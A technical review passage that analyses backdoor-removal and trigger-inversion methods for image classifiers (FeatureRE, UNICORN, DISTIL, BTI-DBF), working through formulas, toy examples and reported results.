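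Wang and colleagues read the lower BA and ASR as confirmation of their argument. The seven-percentage-point drop in BA is large for CIFAR-10, and a user who knows what a ResNet18 normally achieves could become suspicious. But an ASR of 93.67% is hard to call a failure. It is higher than the ASR of the Input-Aware networks in their repair experiments (92.44%) and of their all-to-all patch networks (92.02%), and they treat both as successful attacks. The BA also looks less unusual beside that of their filter, WaNet and Input-Aware networks, which score between 91% and 92% before any repair.

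The test also covers only one way of training against the defence, so it does not measure how much accuracy a better attacker would have to give up. Wang and colleagues do not plot the features of these networks, so it is unclear whether the separation disappeared or FeatureRE failed to find it. In either case, FeatureRE's high detection accuracy on ordinary attacks does not hold against an attacker who trains to evade it.

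The clean-label attack gives their argument some support, even though it does not deliberately evade detection. Its ASR of 86.94% is the lowest in their repair experiments, and it is among the hardest attacks for FeatureRE to detect. Wang and colleagues suspect that its backdoor and benign features are heavily mixed, which would explain both results. In *BAN*, however, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found weak hidden-feature signatures even in patch and Blend backdoors that succeed more than 99% of the time. In their tests, FeatureRE's detection accuracy averaged 72.5% across three architectures.

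## FeatureRE's removal step: flipping neurons without retraining

FeatureRE's search produces a feature mask, which marks the hidden neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), most removal methods identify such neurons and then prune them, fine-tune the network, or do both. FeatureRE instead reverses the sign of the marked activations every time the network processes an image, without changing the network's weights.

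### The flip rule

For a feature vector $a$ with entries $a_i$, the *neuron flip* is

$$\operatorname{Flip}(a)_i=\begin{cases}-a_i & \text{if the mask marks neuron } i\\ \;\;\,a_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and the repaired network is}\qquad M'(x)=B(\operatorname{Flip}(A(x))).$$

The image passes through the first part of the network, $A$, as before. FeatureRE then flips the sign of the marked activations, and the second part, $B$, computes the label from the result. It does this for every image, clean or triggered. In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues credit the idea to AI-Lancet, a 2021 method by Zhao and colleagues for locating neurons that cause errors.

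Unlearning in Neural Cleanse trains the network to give the true label when the trigger is present, so it needs a reconstructed trigger that can be put on an image. FeatureRE's flip is not unlearning in this sense and needs only the mask, not the image-altering network $F$. The published code, *FeatureRE* (2022) by RUSSS, the research group behind the method, does include some training of $F$ as a real trigger. It begins with 100 warm-up rounds, absent from the paper's algorithm, that train $F$ to make the whole network misclassify images.

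Because the flip leaves the weights unchanged, the backdoor is still in them and works in any copy of the network that lacks the flip.

### What the flip does to the scores

In the toy network from the previous section, the scores are cat $=2a_1$, dog $=2a_2$ and target $=a_3+3a_4$. The mask marks only $a_4$, so the flip changes only the target score.

| Image and features before the flip | Cat | Dog | Target before | Target after | Label before → after |
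|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with trigger: (3, 0.5, 0.2, 4) | 6 | 1 | 12.2 | −11.8 | target → cat |
| Clean cat: (3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | cat → cat |
| Clean target-class image: (0.3, 0.2, 4, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | target → target |
| Clean target-class image that relies on $a_4$: (0.3, 0.2, 2, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | −1.6 | target → cat |
| Target-class image with trigger: (0.3, 0.2, 4, 4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 | −8 | target → cat |

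The triggered cat is classified as a cat again, because $a_4$ now lowers the target-class score by as much as it used to raise it. The first clean target-class image is still classified correctly, but its lead over the cat score shrinks from 4.9 to 1.9. The second gets most of its score from $a_4$ and is now misclassified. Benign accuracy (BA) therefore falls when clean images depend on the marked neurons. In this toy network the flip can affect only the target class, but in a real one a marked neuron may also raise or lower the scores of other classes, and the flip reverses those effects too.

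Damage to a single class may barely change average BA. On GTSRB, the flip lowers BA by 0.60 percentage points, or about 76 of the 12,630 test images. That loss is negligible if spread over all 43 sign classes, but if all 76 images belonged to the target class, it would be about a quarter of an average class. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy by class.

In the last row of the table, an image that really belongs to the target class is misclassified once it carries the trigger. If the target were the stop sign, the attacker could no longer turn other signs into stop signs but might be able to hide real ones. Neither of the usual measures would reveal this side effect, because BA is measured on clean images and a lower target score can only reduce the attack success rate (ASR). Wang and colleagues do not report how often triggered images receive their true labels, which would show whether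 the effect occurs in practice.

### Why reverse an activation instead of switching it off

Pruning would set $a_4$ to zero, which is enough in the toy network because the triggered cat's target score falls to 0.2. It would also leave the clean target-class image in the third row with a higher score, 4 instead of 2.5.

Flipping has an advantage over pruning when the mask misses part of the backdoor. Suppose we add a fifth neuron, so that the target score is $a_3+3a_4+3a_5$, and the trigger sets both $a_4$ and $a_5$ to 4, which gives the triggered cat a target score of 24.2. If the mask marks only $a_4$, pruning it (setting it to zero) leaves 12.2, and the cat is still labelled as the target. Flipping it gives $0.2-12+12=0.2$, which is below the cat score of 6, so the image is labelled as a cat. In general, let $T$ be the total amount that the backdoor neurons add to the target score and $P$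 the part that comes from marked ones. Pruning leaves $T-P$, while flipping leaves $T-2P$. Flipping therefore cancels the whole effect even if the marked neurons contribute only half of it.

The toy network's arithmetic also applies to the ResNet18 in the experiments. In RUSSS's code, the features pass through average pooling and then a single linear layer, so each activation adds to or subtracts from a score in proportion to its size. In networks with several layers after the cut, the effect of a sign change is harder to predict.

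The code also softens the rule by letting mask entries take any value between 0 and 1 and multiplying each activation by $1-2m_i$. An entry of 1 fully flips the activation, 0.5 sets it to zero, and 0.9 multiplies it by −0.8. The code includes an option to prune neurons instead of flipping them, but the paper has no results for it, so it is unknown how much of the repair's success is due to the sign reversal and how much to a good mask.

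### Removal results with ten clean images per class

Wang and colleagues compare the flip with two methods that retrain the network. One is NAD, from *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images to serve as a "teacher", then fine-tunes the original network on the same images with an added loss term that penalises differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. These maps show where in the image a network's inner layers respond most strongly.

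The second method is I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021). It treats removal as a minimax problem, in which one step searches for an input change that misleads the network and the other trains the network to resist that change. Unlike Neural Cleanse's unlearning, it assumes nothing about the trigger's shape.

Each cell below gives ASR first and BA second.

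| Dataset and attack | Before repair | NAD | I-BAU | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, filter | 98.98% / 91.30% | 28.23% / 81.66% | 18.22% / 87.45% | 0.29% / 91.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.17% / 91.84% | 27.52% / 83.60% | 6.84% / 87.52% | 0.04% / 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 92.44% / 91.62% | 34.00% / 84.03% | 10.33% / 86.88% | 0.38% / 91.43% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 99.70% / 99.02% | 62.76% / 70.35% | 0.86% / 91.74% | 0.00% / 98.42% |
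| MNIST, WaNet | 94.52% / 99.22% | 48.21% / 65.87% | 0.22% / 94.87% | 0.63% / 99.20% |

On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE brings the ASR below 0.4% for all three attacks and lowers BA by at most 0.19 points. On MNIST and the traffic signs, its advantage over I-BAU is almost entirely in BA, because I-BAU also gets the ASR below 1% on both and has a lower ASR than FeatureRE on MNIST. The 0.26% in the paper's abstract is the average ASR over all five rows.

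Some of these ASRs are lower than they would be in a network without a backdoor. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.8% accuracy mislabels 8.2% of images, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give the target label to about 0.9% of images from other classes. After the flip, only 0.04% of warped images get that label. This fits the toy example, where the triggered cat's target score ends far below a clean cat's. The flip seems to push triggered images away from the target label as well as cancel the trigger.

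On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues also tested three further attacks, without the two baselines.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all patch | 92.02% | 1.15% | 93.66% | 92.86% |
| Clean-label | 86.94% | 2.62% | 93.51% | 92.94% |
| SIG | 99.09% | 1.22% | 93.73% | 93.47% |

Both ASR and BA are slightly worse here than for the filter, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks. ASR after removal is highest for the clean-label backdoor, as expected if its features are mixed with benign ones. The all-to-all result is harder to interpret because the search by class pairs can yield ten masks for such a backdoor in a ten-class network, and the paper does not explain how it combines them.

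### How widely the backdoor is spread

Wang and colleagues varied the limit on mask size for WaNet on CIFAR-10. The counts in the second column are based on an assumed total of 8,192 activations, the number in a ResNet18's last convolutional layer.

| Mask limit | Activations, roughly | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 91.92% | 57.75% |
| 2% | 164 | 91.87% | 0.50% |
| 3% | 246 | 91.85% | 0.06% |
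| 5% (default) | 410 | 91.79% | 0.04% |
| 6% | 492 | 91.65% | 0.00% |
| 7% | 573 | 90.08% | 0.00% |

Flipping 1% of the features still leaves more than half of the warped images triggering the backdoor, so the backdoor is not confined to a handful of neurons. Doubling the mask to 2% nearly eliminates its effect. But the backdoor could well extend to neurons outside the mask, because flipping the neurons that carry about half of its effect is enough to disable it.

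BA falls by more than 1.5 points when the limit rises from 6% to 7%, presumably because the mask starts to include neurons that are important for classifying clean images. Any limit from 2% to 6% works well for this attack and network. The ablation covers only WaNet, so it is unclear whether the same range suits other backdoors.

In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between triggering a backdoor and removing one. They ranked neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they responded to the trigger. The top 1% could activate the backdoor with every other neuron switched off, but removing it on GTSRB required pruning close to 30%. Many lower-ranked neurons could evidently activate it without the top ones. At the last convolutional layer, pruning at most 8% of the neurons brought the ASR below 1% on all four patch networks and lowered BA by less than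 0.8 points. So for patches, a trigger reconstructed in pixels can already guide an effective repair at the layer FeatureRE uses.

The other settings affect the flip less. Tightening or loosening the bounds on pixel change and spread left the ASR between 0.02% and 0.08%. Using five clean images per class instead of ten hurts detection, but the ASR after the flip was still only 0.08%, and BA was 91.03%, about 0.8 points below the default.

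### What the removal experiment leaves open

Ten images per class is very little for a method that retrains the network. Li and colleagues designed NAD for 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, and the defender here has 100. With 2,500 images, NAD lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22% and lost 2.66 points of accuracy. None of the six attacks used a filter, a warp or an Input-Aware trigger, so NAD might have struggled with these even with more data. Still, NAD's BA falls here by about eight to ten points on CIFAR-10 and by 33 on MNIST, which looks like overfitting to a tiny training set, a risk Li and colleagues describe. The comparison shows that flipping neurons needs less data than NAD, but not that it would work better if both had ample data.

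I-BAU is the fairer comparison, because *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* claims that the method works with only 100 clean samples. FeatureRE's lead over I-BAU on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence, particularly for the filter, where I-BAU leaves an ASR of 18.22%. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

The removal figures also seem to assume that detection has succeeded. FeatureRE missed two of the 20 WaNet networks in the detection test. If just one of the 20 had kept its ASR of about 98%, the average after repair would be close to 5% instead of 0.04%. Either the missed networks were left out, or the search found a usable mask in them once it had the right target label. In RUSSS's code, the example repair command takes a target label as input, while the example detection command tries all labels. In practice,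 a defender has to get that label from detection, so a backdoor that detection misses is not removed.

Several attacks are missing from the removal tests. The main removal table has no all-to-one patch, although it is the simplest backdoor and one that FeatureRE detects almost perfectly. This gap matters because the repair failed on BadNets and BppAttack networks in later tests. Wang and colleagues used ISSBA only for detection, so Input-Aware is the only sample-specific trigger in the removal results. They also tested the adaptive attacker who trains against FeatureRE only for detection. All the removal tests use 32 by 32 pixel images.

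The experiment has no pixel-space baseline either. Wang and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse's unlearning on the filter, WaNet and Input-Aware networks, so their results do not show whether reconstruction from hidden features removes these backdoors better. Pixel-space unlearning would probably fail on a warp, but this needs testing because it worked on the Trojan Square network even though the reconstructed trigger matched the real one poorly.

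## UNICORN: learning the space in which the trigger was made

FeatureRE never tests whether the whole network misclassifies its altered images, so its search can end without a trigger that a defender could apply to an image. UNICORN searches for such a trigger directly, using the idea that a filter or a warp can be as simple as a patch if the image is first converted to different coordinates.

### One formula for patches, filters and warps

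Wang and colleagues define a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is an invertible map from the pixels to another representation of the same image. The mask $m$ and pattern $t$ overwrite part of that representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps the result back to pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the pixel formula from Neural Cleanse.

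A filter that turns a picture grey mixes the colour channels, so it does not fit the pixel formula. It fits the new formula if $\phi$ rewrites each pixel's red, green and blue values as their average, red minus the average, and green minus the average. A pixel of (200, 100, 60) becomes (120, 80, −20). The mask is 1 and the pattern is 0 on the two differences, which gives (120, 0, 0). Mapping back gives (120, 120, 120), a grey pixel. The same mask and pattern work for every colour.

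For a warp, $\phi$ has to combine neighbouring pixels. Take a row of two pixels, where the warp leaves the left one alone and replaces the right one with the average of both. Let $\phi$ keep the left pixel and replace the right one with the difference between them. The warp then halves the difference, which a mask value of 0.5 and a pattern value of 0 reproduce exactly:

| Pixels | After $\phi$ | After mask and pattern | Back in pixels |
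|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | (0, 8) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (8, 8) | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | (8, 8) |

As in the earlier grid, the right-hand pixel starts at 8 in both rows and changes in only one. Longer rows need a more complicated $\phi$, because each difference also depends on the one before it. Wang and colleagues do not write out $\phi$ for filters or warps, and the defender would not know which $\phi$ the attacker used, so UNICORN learns it.

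### The search

Two UNets, $P$ and $Q$, stand in for $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$. For each possible target label $y_t$, UNICORN trains them together with the mask and pattern:

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,m,\,t,\,m'}\; L\big(M(\tilde{x}),\,y_t\big),\qquad \tilde{x}=Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|Q(P(x))-x\|<0.01,\qquad \|m\|<10\%\ \text{of the input space},\qquad \operatorname{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x)>0.85,$$

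$$L\big(B(m'\odot A(\tilde{x})+(1-m')\odot A(z)),\,y_t\big)<0.5 .$$

As before, $M$ is the suspect network, $A$ is its first part up to the last convolutional layer, and $B$ is the rest. The image $z$ is clean and different from $x$. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images' local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. As in FeatureRE, the bounds act as penalties, and here their weights drop to zero once the bounds are met.

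The first bound makes $Q$ undo $P$ on clean images, so that any change comes from the mask and pattern. But once the mask and pattern have overwritten some entries, $Q$ receives a representation that $P$ might never produce, and the bound does not restrict what $Q$ does with it. For example, $Q$ could learn to warp the whole image whenever the pattern is present. This freedom is useful because the grey filter above needs a mask on two thirds of the entries and the limit is a tenth. It also lets the search find image changes unrelated to the backdoor, though.

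The last bound, which Wang and colleagues call the *disentanglement constraint*, is meant to rule those out. A second mask, $m'$, marks up to 10% of the hidden features. UNICORN combines those features from the triggered image with the rest from the unrelated clean image $z$, and requires the mixture to get the target label. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for that label.

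In the earlier toy network, the scores are cat $=2a_1$, dog $=2a_2$ and target $=a_3+3a_4$. If the search alters a cat image so that its features become (0.1, 0.1, 2, 0.5), the target score is 3.5 and the cat score is only 0.2. The network then chooses the target class, but mostly because the cat feature $a_1$ is now so low. For a dog image with features (0.4, 2.8, 0.3, 0.2), substituting the altered image's $a_3$ and $a_4$ raises the target score only to 3.5, below the dog score of 5.6, so the change fails the test. A trigger that raises $a_4$ to 4 passes it with any cat or dog.

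Wang and colleagues checked this property on a ResNet18 with a patch backdoor. They kept the part of the features that responded to the trigger and replaced the rest with features from 100 random clean images. The network still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. This is more direct evidence than FeatureRE's plots, but it covers only one attack.

### How this differs from FeatureRE

FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger as a set of hidden-feature values shared by all triggered images, and uses its image-altering network only to keep those values realistic. UNICORN reconstructs a change to the image and uses the hidden features to check it. It computes its main loss by running the altered image through the whole network, so the loss would be high for the earlier cat image, which counted as a success under FeatureRE's splice although the network still classified it as a cat. UNICORN's published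 objective also does not bound the spread of the marked features, as FeatureRE's does, so their values can differ between images as long as they force the target label.

### How often the reconstructed triggers work

Wang and colleagues gave each method ten clean images per class and measured how often its reconstructed trigger made the network misclassify unseen test images. The table shows their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The third column gives the best result among four methods that search for a fixed pixel pattern: Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, TABOR and a method that adds a topological constraint to the trigger's shape.

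| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | Best of four pixel methods | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 94.57% | 99.61% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 91.74% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 89.69% | 91.32% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 69.94% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 64.86% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 60.18% | 99.33% |

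UNICORN's lead is small for the three triggers that a pixel pattern can copy or approximate, and between 24 and 39 points for the others. The Neural Cleanse figures need some caution, because the method normally enlarges the pattern until it fools the classifier on more than 99% of the available clean images. A rate of 61.90% could mean that the pattern fits the 100 available images but works less well on new ones, or that this version stopped the pattern from growing, and Wang and colleagues do not say which.

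Across nine architectures and two datasets, UNICORN's triggers succeed 95.60% of the time on average. The lowest success rate is 82.29%, for BppAttack on MobileNetV2, and the rate for WaNet on Wide-ResNet34 is 84.45%. UNICORN reports a backdoor only if a label's reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time, and five of the 88 combinations of network and attack fall below that threshold.

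In a detection test on ResNet18 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks, UNICORN detected all 20 filter backdoors and 18 of the 20 WaNet backdoors, with one false alarm. FeatureRE also detected 18 of 20 WaNet backdoors in its own test, so modelling the trigger's space gives no visible gain in detecting warps. None of the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues tested used a generator, as Input-Aware does, or a steganographic encoder, as ISSBA does. The formula could in principle describe such triggers, since $\phi$ may turn one fixed pattern into different pixel changes for different images.

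### What the hidden-feature check contributes

On EfficientNetB0, removing the disentanglement constraint lowers the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%. For WaNet, the rate falls from 85.93% to 58.82%. The likely cause is overfitting. Dropping the constraint can make it easier to reach a low loss on the 100 images used in the search, but the two flexible networks can do this with changes that fail on other images. The constraint favours changes that work generally, because it requires the trigger's features to override those of a random second image.

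Wang and colleagues also added the constraint to Neural Cleanse. Together, the two experiments separate the effect of the hidden features from the effect of the richer trigger formula, at least for the 1977 filter:

| Search for the 1977 filter | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask and pattern (ResNet18) | 63.63% | 70.35% |
| Learned space (EfficientNetB0) | 63.20% | 92.42% |

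The architectures differ, so small differences in their results are weak evidence. But constraining the hidden features helps only slightly when the search cannot express a filter. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse also raised its detection accuracy by only 2.5 points, to 55%. Without the constraint, a search that can express a filter does no better than Neural Cleanse.

### A trigger that works may not be the planted one

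A high success rate shows that a reconstructed trigger *works*, but not that it is *faithful*, meaning that it resembles the planted trigger or acts through the same features. When the planted trigger was a patch in the upper right corner, UNICORN found a patch of the same colour in the same corner. For filters, warps and BppAttack, it found changes across the whole image that look roughly like the originals. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the backdoors, which also respond to triggers close to the planted one.

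UNICORN measures faithfulness on EfficientNetB0 by the cosine similarity between the hidden features that the original and reconstructed triggers produce, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. On this architecture, the reconstructed filter trigger works more often than the reconstructed WaNet trigger (92.42% against 85.93%) but resembles its original less.

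The tolerance for nearby triggers also helps the search, because gradient descent can find a trigger more easily if the network's output changes slowly around it. Researchers in the TrojAI programme, which also funded UNICORN, exploited this with GRASP, an attack that evades gradient-based searches by narrowing the region around the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the programme's most successful approach to detection. The report adds that the approach assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and that it struggles when several triggers share a target label.

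Some working triggers are unrelated to the planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training often leaves "natural Trojans", shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. A flexible search may find one of these, or an adversarial perturbation, in a clean network. Xu and colleagues report that UNICORN's default settings produced triggers that misled every network they tried, including clean ones.

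Fine-tuning on a reconstructed trigger may leave the planted one working if the two raise different features. Suppose the toy network's target score is $a_3+3a_4+3a_5$, and the planted trigger raises $a_4$ to 4 while the reconstructed one raises $a_5$ to 4. Either trigger makes the network classify a cat as the target class. Fine-tuning on the reconstructed trigger could disable it by reducing the weight on $a_5$ to zero, but the planted trigger would still give a target score of about 12 against a cat score of 6.

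Unlearning with an unfaithful trigger sometimes removes the backdoor anyway, as it did for Neural Cleanse on the Trojan Square network. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers brought the ASR below 30%, provided the defender knew the target label. It argues that precision matters again for newer attacks, which hide the trigger among the image's own features. Fine-tuning can also fail to remove the backdoor even when the reconstructed trigger works well. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a new search often finds another working trigger afterwards.

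### Fine-tuning on UNICORN's triggers

Wang and colleagues mention removal as a use for reconstructed triggers, but they report no removal experiment in the paper or its appendices. The appendices cover detection, feature similarity, running time (2.7 times that of Neural Cleanse) and the stability of the search. The claim that UNICORN handles many kinds of trigger therefore applies only to finding them.

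Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) include a removal test in their evaluation of their own method, *DISTIL*. DISTIL searches for a trigger with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the suspect network's gradient steers the picture towards a chosen target label and away from a chosen source label, and DISTIL adds random noise to disrupt fragile adversarial patterns. DISTIL then adds the resulting candidate trigger to clean images of the source class to measure how far the network's predictions move towards the target label. The search itself needs no clean images and uses the network's output instead of its hidden features.

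The generator limits the search to patterns that resemble natural images. When Mirzaei and colleagues optimised pixels directly, DISTIL's average detection score over six rounds of the TrojAI competition fell from about 81% to 66%. Removing only the added noise lowered it by about three points. Limiting the search seems to help, consistent with the concern that an unrestricted search finds irrelevant triggers.

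UNICORN does much worse in Mirzaei and colleagues' detection tests than in its own paper. It scores 65.3% for WaNet on CIFAR-10, close to Neural Cleanse's 63.7%, though it beats Neural Cleanse on Input-Aware (73.1% against 58.1%). In the TrojAI rounds, where most triggers are patches, UNICORN scores below both Neural Cleanse and K-Arm every time. Mirzaei and colleagues had an interest in strong results for DISTIL, and their networks included vision transformers and other architectures that Wang and colleagues did not test. Even so, the gap suggests that UNICORN's results depend heavily on the networks and settings.

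For the removal test, they fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on correctly labeled images containing each method's reconstructed triggers and on 1% of the clean training data. Each cell gives the ASR of the attacker's trigger, then BA. SSBA is their name for ISSBA.

| Attack | Before repair | Neural Cleanse's triggers | UNICORN's triggers | DISTIL's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.4% / 91.7% | 9.5% / 86.3% | 12.2% / 89.0% | 8.6% / 90.3% |
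| Blend | 99.7% / 93.6% | 8.9% / 85.9% | 10.4% / 90.6% | 5.3% / 89.1% |
| SIG | 97.1% / 84.5% | 32.8% / 78.2% | 20.3% / 81.7% | 12.8% / 82.5% |
| WaNet | 85.7% / 87.8% | 14.3% / 91.5% | 14.7% / 85.0% | 10.5% / 86.1% |
| Input-Aware | 94.6% / 89.6% | 38.4% / 85.0% | 25.6% / 87.7% | 7.4% / 87.2% |
| SSBA | 97.1% / 92.8% | 14.2% / 89.1% | 15.0% / 91.4% | 7.9% / 86.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% / 93.8% | 97.6% / 87.9% | 81.0% / 92.3% | 9.0% / 88.4% |

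BppAttack shows that a reconstructed trigger can reliably fool a network and still do little to remove its backdoor. UNICORN's triggers for this attack worked 93.92% of the time on average in tests by Wang and colleagues, but fine-tuning on them left an ASR of 81.0% in tests by Mirzaei and colleagues. The comparison is indirect, because Mirzaei and colleagues do not report how often UNICORN's triggers fooled the networks they tested. The TrojAI programme scores a repair by its *fidelity*, the fraction of the ASR removed multiplied by the fraction of BA kept. On BppAttack, UNICORN's repair scores 0.19 out of 1 and DISTIL's scores 0.86.

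UNICORN's triggers improve on Neural Cleanse's for SIG, Input-Aware and BppAttack, but not for WaNet or SSBA. The WaNet result is surprising because a fixed pixel pattern cannot express a warp, yet unlearning such a pattern lowers the ASR to 14.3%. Plain fine-tuning may account for much of that drop. Mirzaei and colleagues include no control trained on clean images alone, so the table cannot separate the effect of the triggers from that of the extra training.

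The DISTIL paper credits the method's results to reconstructed triggers that closely resemble the planted ones. This cannot explain the result on WaNet, where DISTIL has the lowest ASR of the three methods. For each pair of classes, DISTIL's trigger is a single image added to every picture, which cannot reproduce a warp any better than Neural Cleanse's pattern can.

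## BTI-DBF: isolating benign features, then fine-tuning on generated triggers

FeatureRE and UNICORN both look for features that push images towards a particular label, and repeat the search for one candidate label after another. BTI-DBF, short for "backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features", works the other way round. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from what the defender does have, which is a set of clean, correctly labelled images. Their method uses these to find the hidden features that support correct predictions, and treats the remaining features as the backdoor's. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the remaining features change, and fine-tunes the classifier on the altered images with their true labels. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues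 who wrote *BAN*, which later found a flaw in the method.)

### Finding the benign features

BTI-DBF cuts the classifier in the same place as FeatureRE, with the convolutional layers $A$ before the cut and the fully connected layers $B$ after it. Its feature mask $m$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each hidden feature. Here a 1 marks a *benign* feature, the reverse of FeatureRE's mask. The search for the mask is

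$$\min_{m}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(B(A(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the true label of the clean image $x$. The first loss is low when the features kept by the mask are enough for a correct prediction. The second has a minus sign, so the objective also improves when the leftover features give a wrong prediction.

In the toy network from the earlier sections (cat $=2a_1$, dog $=2a_2$, target $=a_3+3a_4$), the mask we want is (1, 1, 1, 0). For the clean cat image (3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the kept features give scores of 6, 1 and 0.2, so the network still predicts a cat. The remaining feature, $a_4$, gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.3 on its own, so the network predicts the target class. The mask therefore satisfies both parts of the objective, neither of which uses the attacker's target class.

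BTI-DBF saves a lot of time by not scanning over labels. Xu and colleagues report that it takes about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, more than 20 times faster than UNICORN and more than 3 times faster than the quickest pixel-space method they tried. BTI-DBF can still be slow on large images. In *BAN*'s timings, it took 77 seconds on CIFAR-10 but about 97 minutes on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Unlike FeatureRE, the method also doesn't model the backdoor as a fixed set of feature values or limit the mask to a preset share of the features. The lack of a limit on the mask's size turned out to be a weakness.

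### Generating a trigger without a target label

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a generator $G$, a UNet like the one in FeatureRE, to turn clean images into triggered ones:

$$\min_{G}\;\sum_{x}\Big(\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-G(x)\|\le\tau .$$

The first distance keeps the benign features close to their clean values. The second, again with a minus sign, pushes the remaining features as far as possible from their clean values. The bound $\tau$, set to 0.3 in the experiments, limits how much the image can change.

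In the toy network, $G$ would learn to make a small image change that alters $a_4$ without altering $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$. The objective rewards a fall in $a_4$ as much as a rise, but most image classifiers use activations that cannot go below zero. A backdoor neuron whose activation is near zero on clean images therefore has much more room to rise, and the planted trigger already raises it.

BTI-DBF's objective, unlike UNICORN's, doesn't require the network to misclassify $G(x)$, so the method relies entirely on the mask having found the right features. For example, if every mask entry is 0, the first distance vanishes and $G$ changes all the features as much as it can, whereas if every entry is 1, the second distance vanishes and $G$ can minimize the objective by returning the image unchanged.

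Xu and colleagues tested the all-zero mask as an ablation on CIFAR-10. They fed the generated images to the backdoored network and took the most frequent prediction as the detected target label. This matched the attacker's label in 98% to 100% of trials with the learned mask, but with the all-zero mask it matched in only 22% of trials for Input-Aware, 24% for WaNet and 68% for a patch. They did not test a mask of ones.

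### Fine-tuning until the trigger makes no difference

To remove the backdoor, BTI-DBF fine-tunes all the classifier's weights $w$ on pairs of clean and generated images:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L(M(x),y)+L(M(G(x)),y)+\|A(x)-A(G(x))\|\Big].$$

The first two terms train the network to predict the true label for an image with and without the generated trigger, much like pixel-space unlearning in Neural Cleanse. The third term is new and trains the network to produce similar hidden features for both versions of the image.

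If the third term reached zero, $x$ and $G(x)$ would have identical hidden features, so $B$ would give them identical scores and the network would be *invariant* to $G$. The label terms alone do not require identical features. In the toy network, fine-tuning could satisfy them by cutting the weight on $a_4$ from 3 to 0, even though $a_4$ would still jump whenever the trigger appears. The third term can shrink only if the earlier layers stop responding to the trigger. In practice, training reduces this term without bringing it to zero, and does so only for the available clean images and the generators that the search produces. Whether the network also ignores the attacker's trigger depends on whether $G$ activates the same features.

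The generator and the classifier take turns. Each of five rounds has three steps:

1. Reset the mask to zero and optimise it for 20 iterations, with a step size of 0.01.
2. Train the generator for 30 iterations, also with a step size of 0.01. Whenever its pixel change exceeds $\tau$, it drops the feature objective and only reduces the pixel change.
3. Fine-tune the classifier for 20 iterations with a step size of 0.001.

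The paper reports iterations instead of epochs, and its pseudocode omits mini-batches, so an iteration is probably one pass through the clean images. If so, the classifier gets about 100 epochs of fine-tuning in total.

Repeating the search matters because the classifier's features change as it trains, so a trigger that worked at first may no longer be the one to remove. On CIFAR-10, repeating it reduced the ASR from 21.54% to 1.36% for the patch backdoor, from 31.79% to 7.92% for Blend, from 42.31% to 5.02% for BppAttack, from 10.51% to 0.94% for WaNet, and from 6.84% to 1.22% for Input-Aware. Some of the gain may come from the additional fine-tuning, since Xu and colleagues report no run that trains for as long on a single generator.

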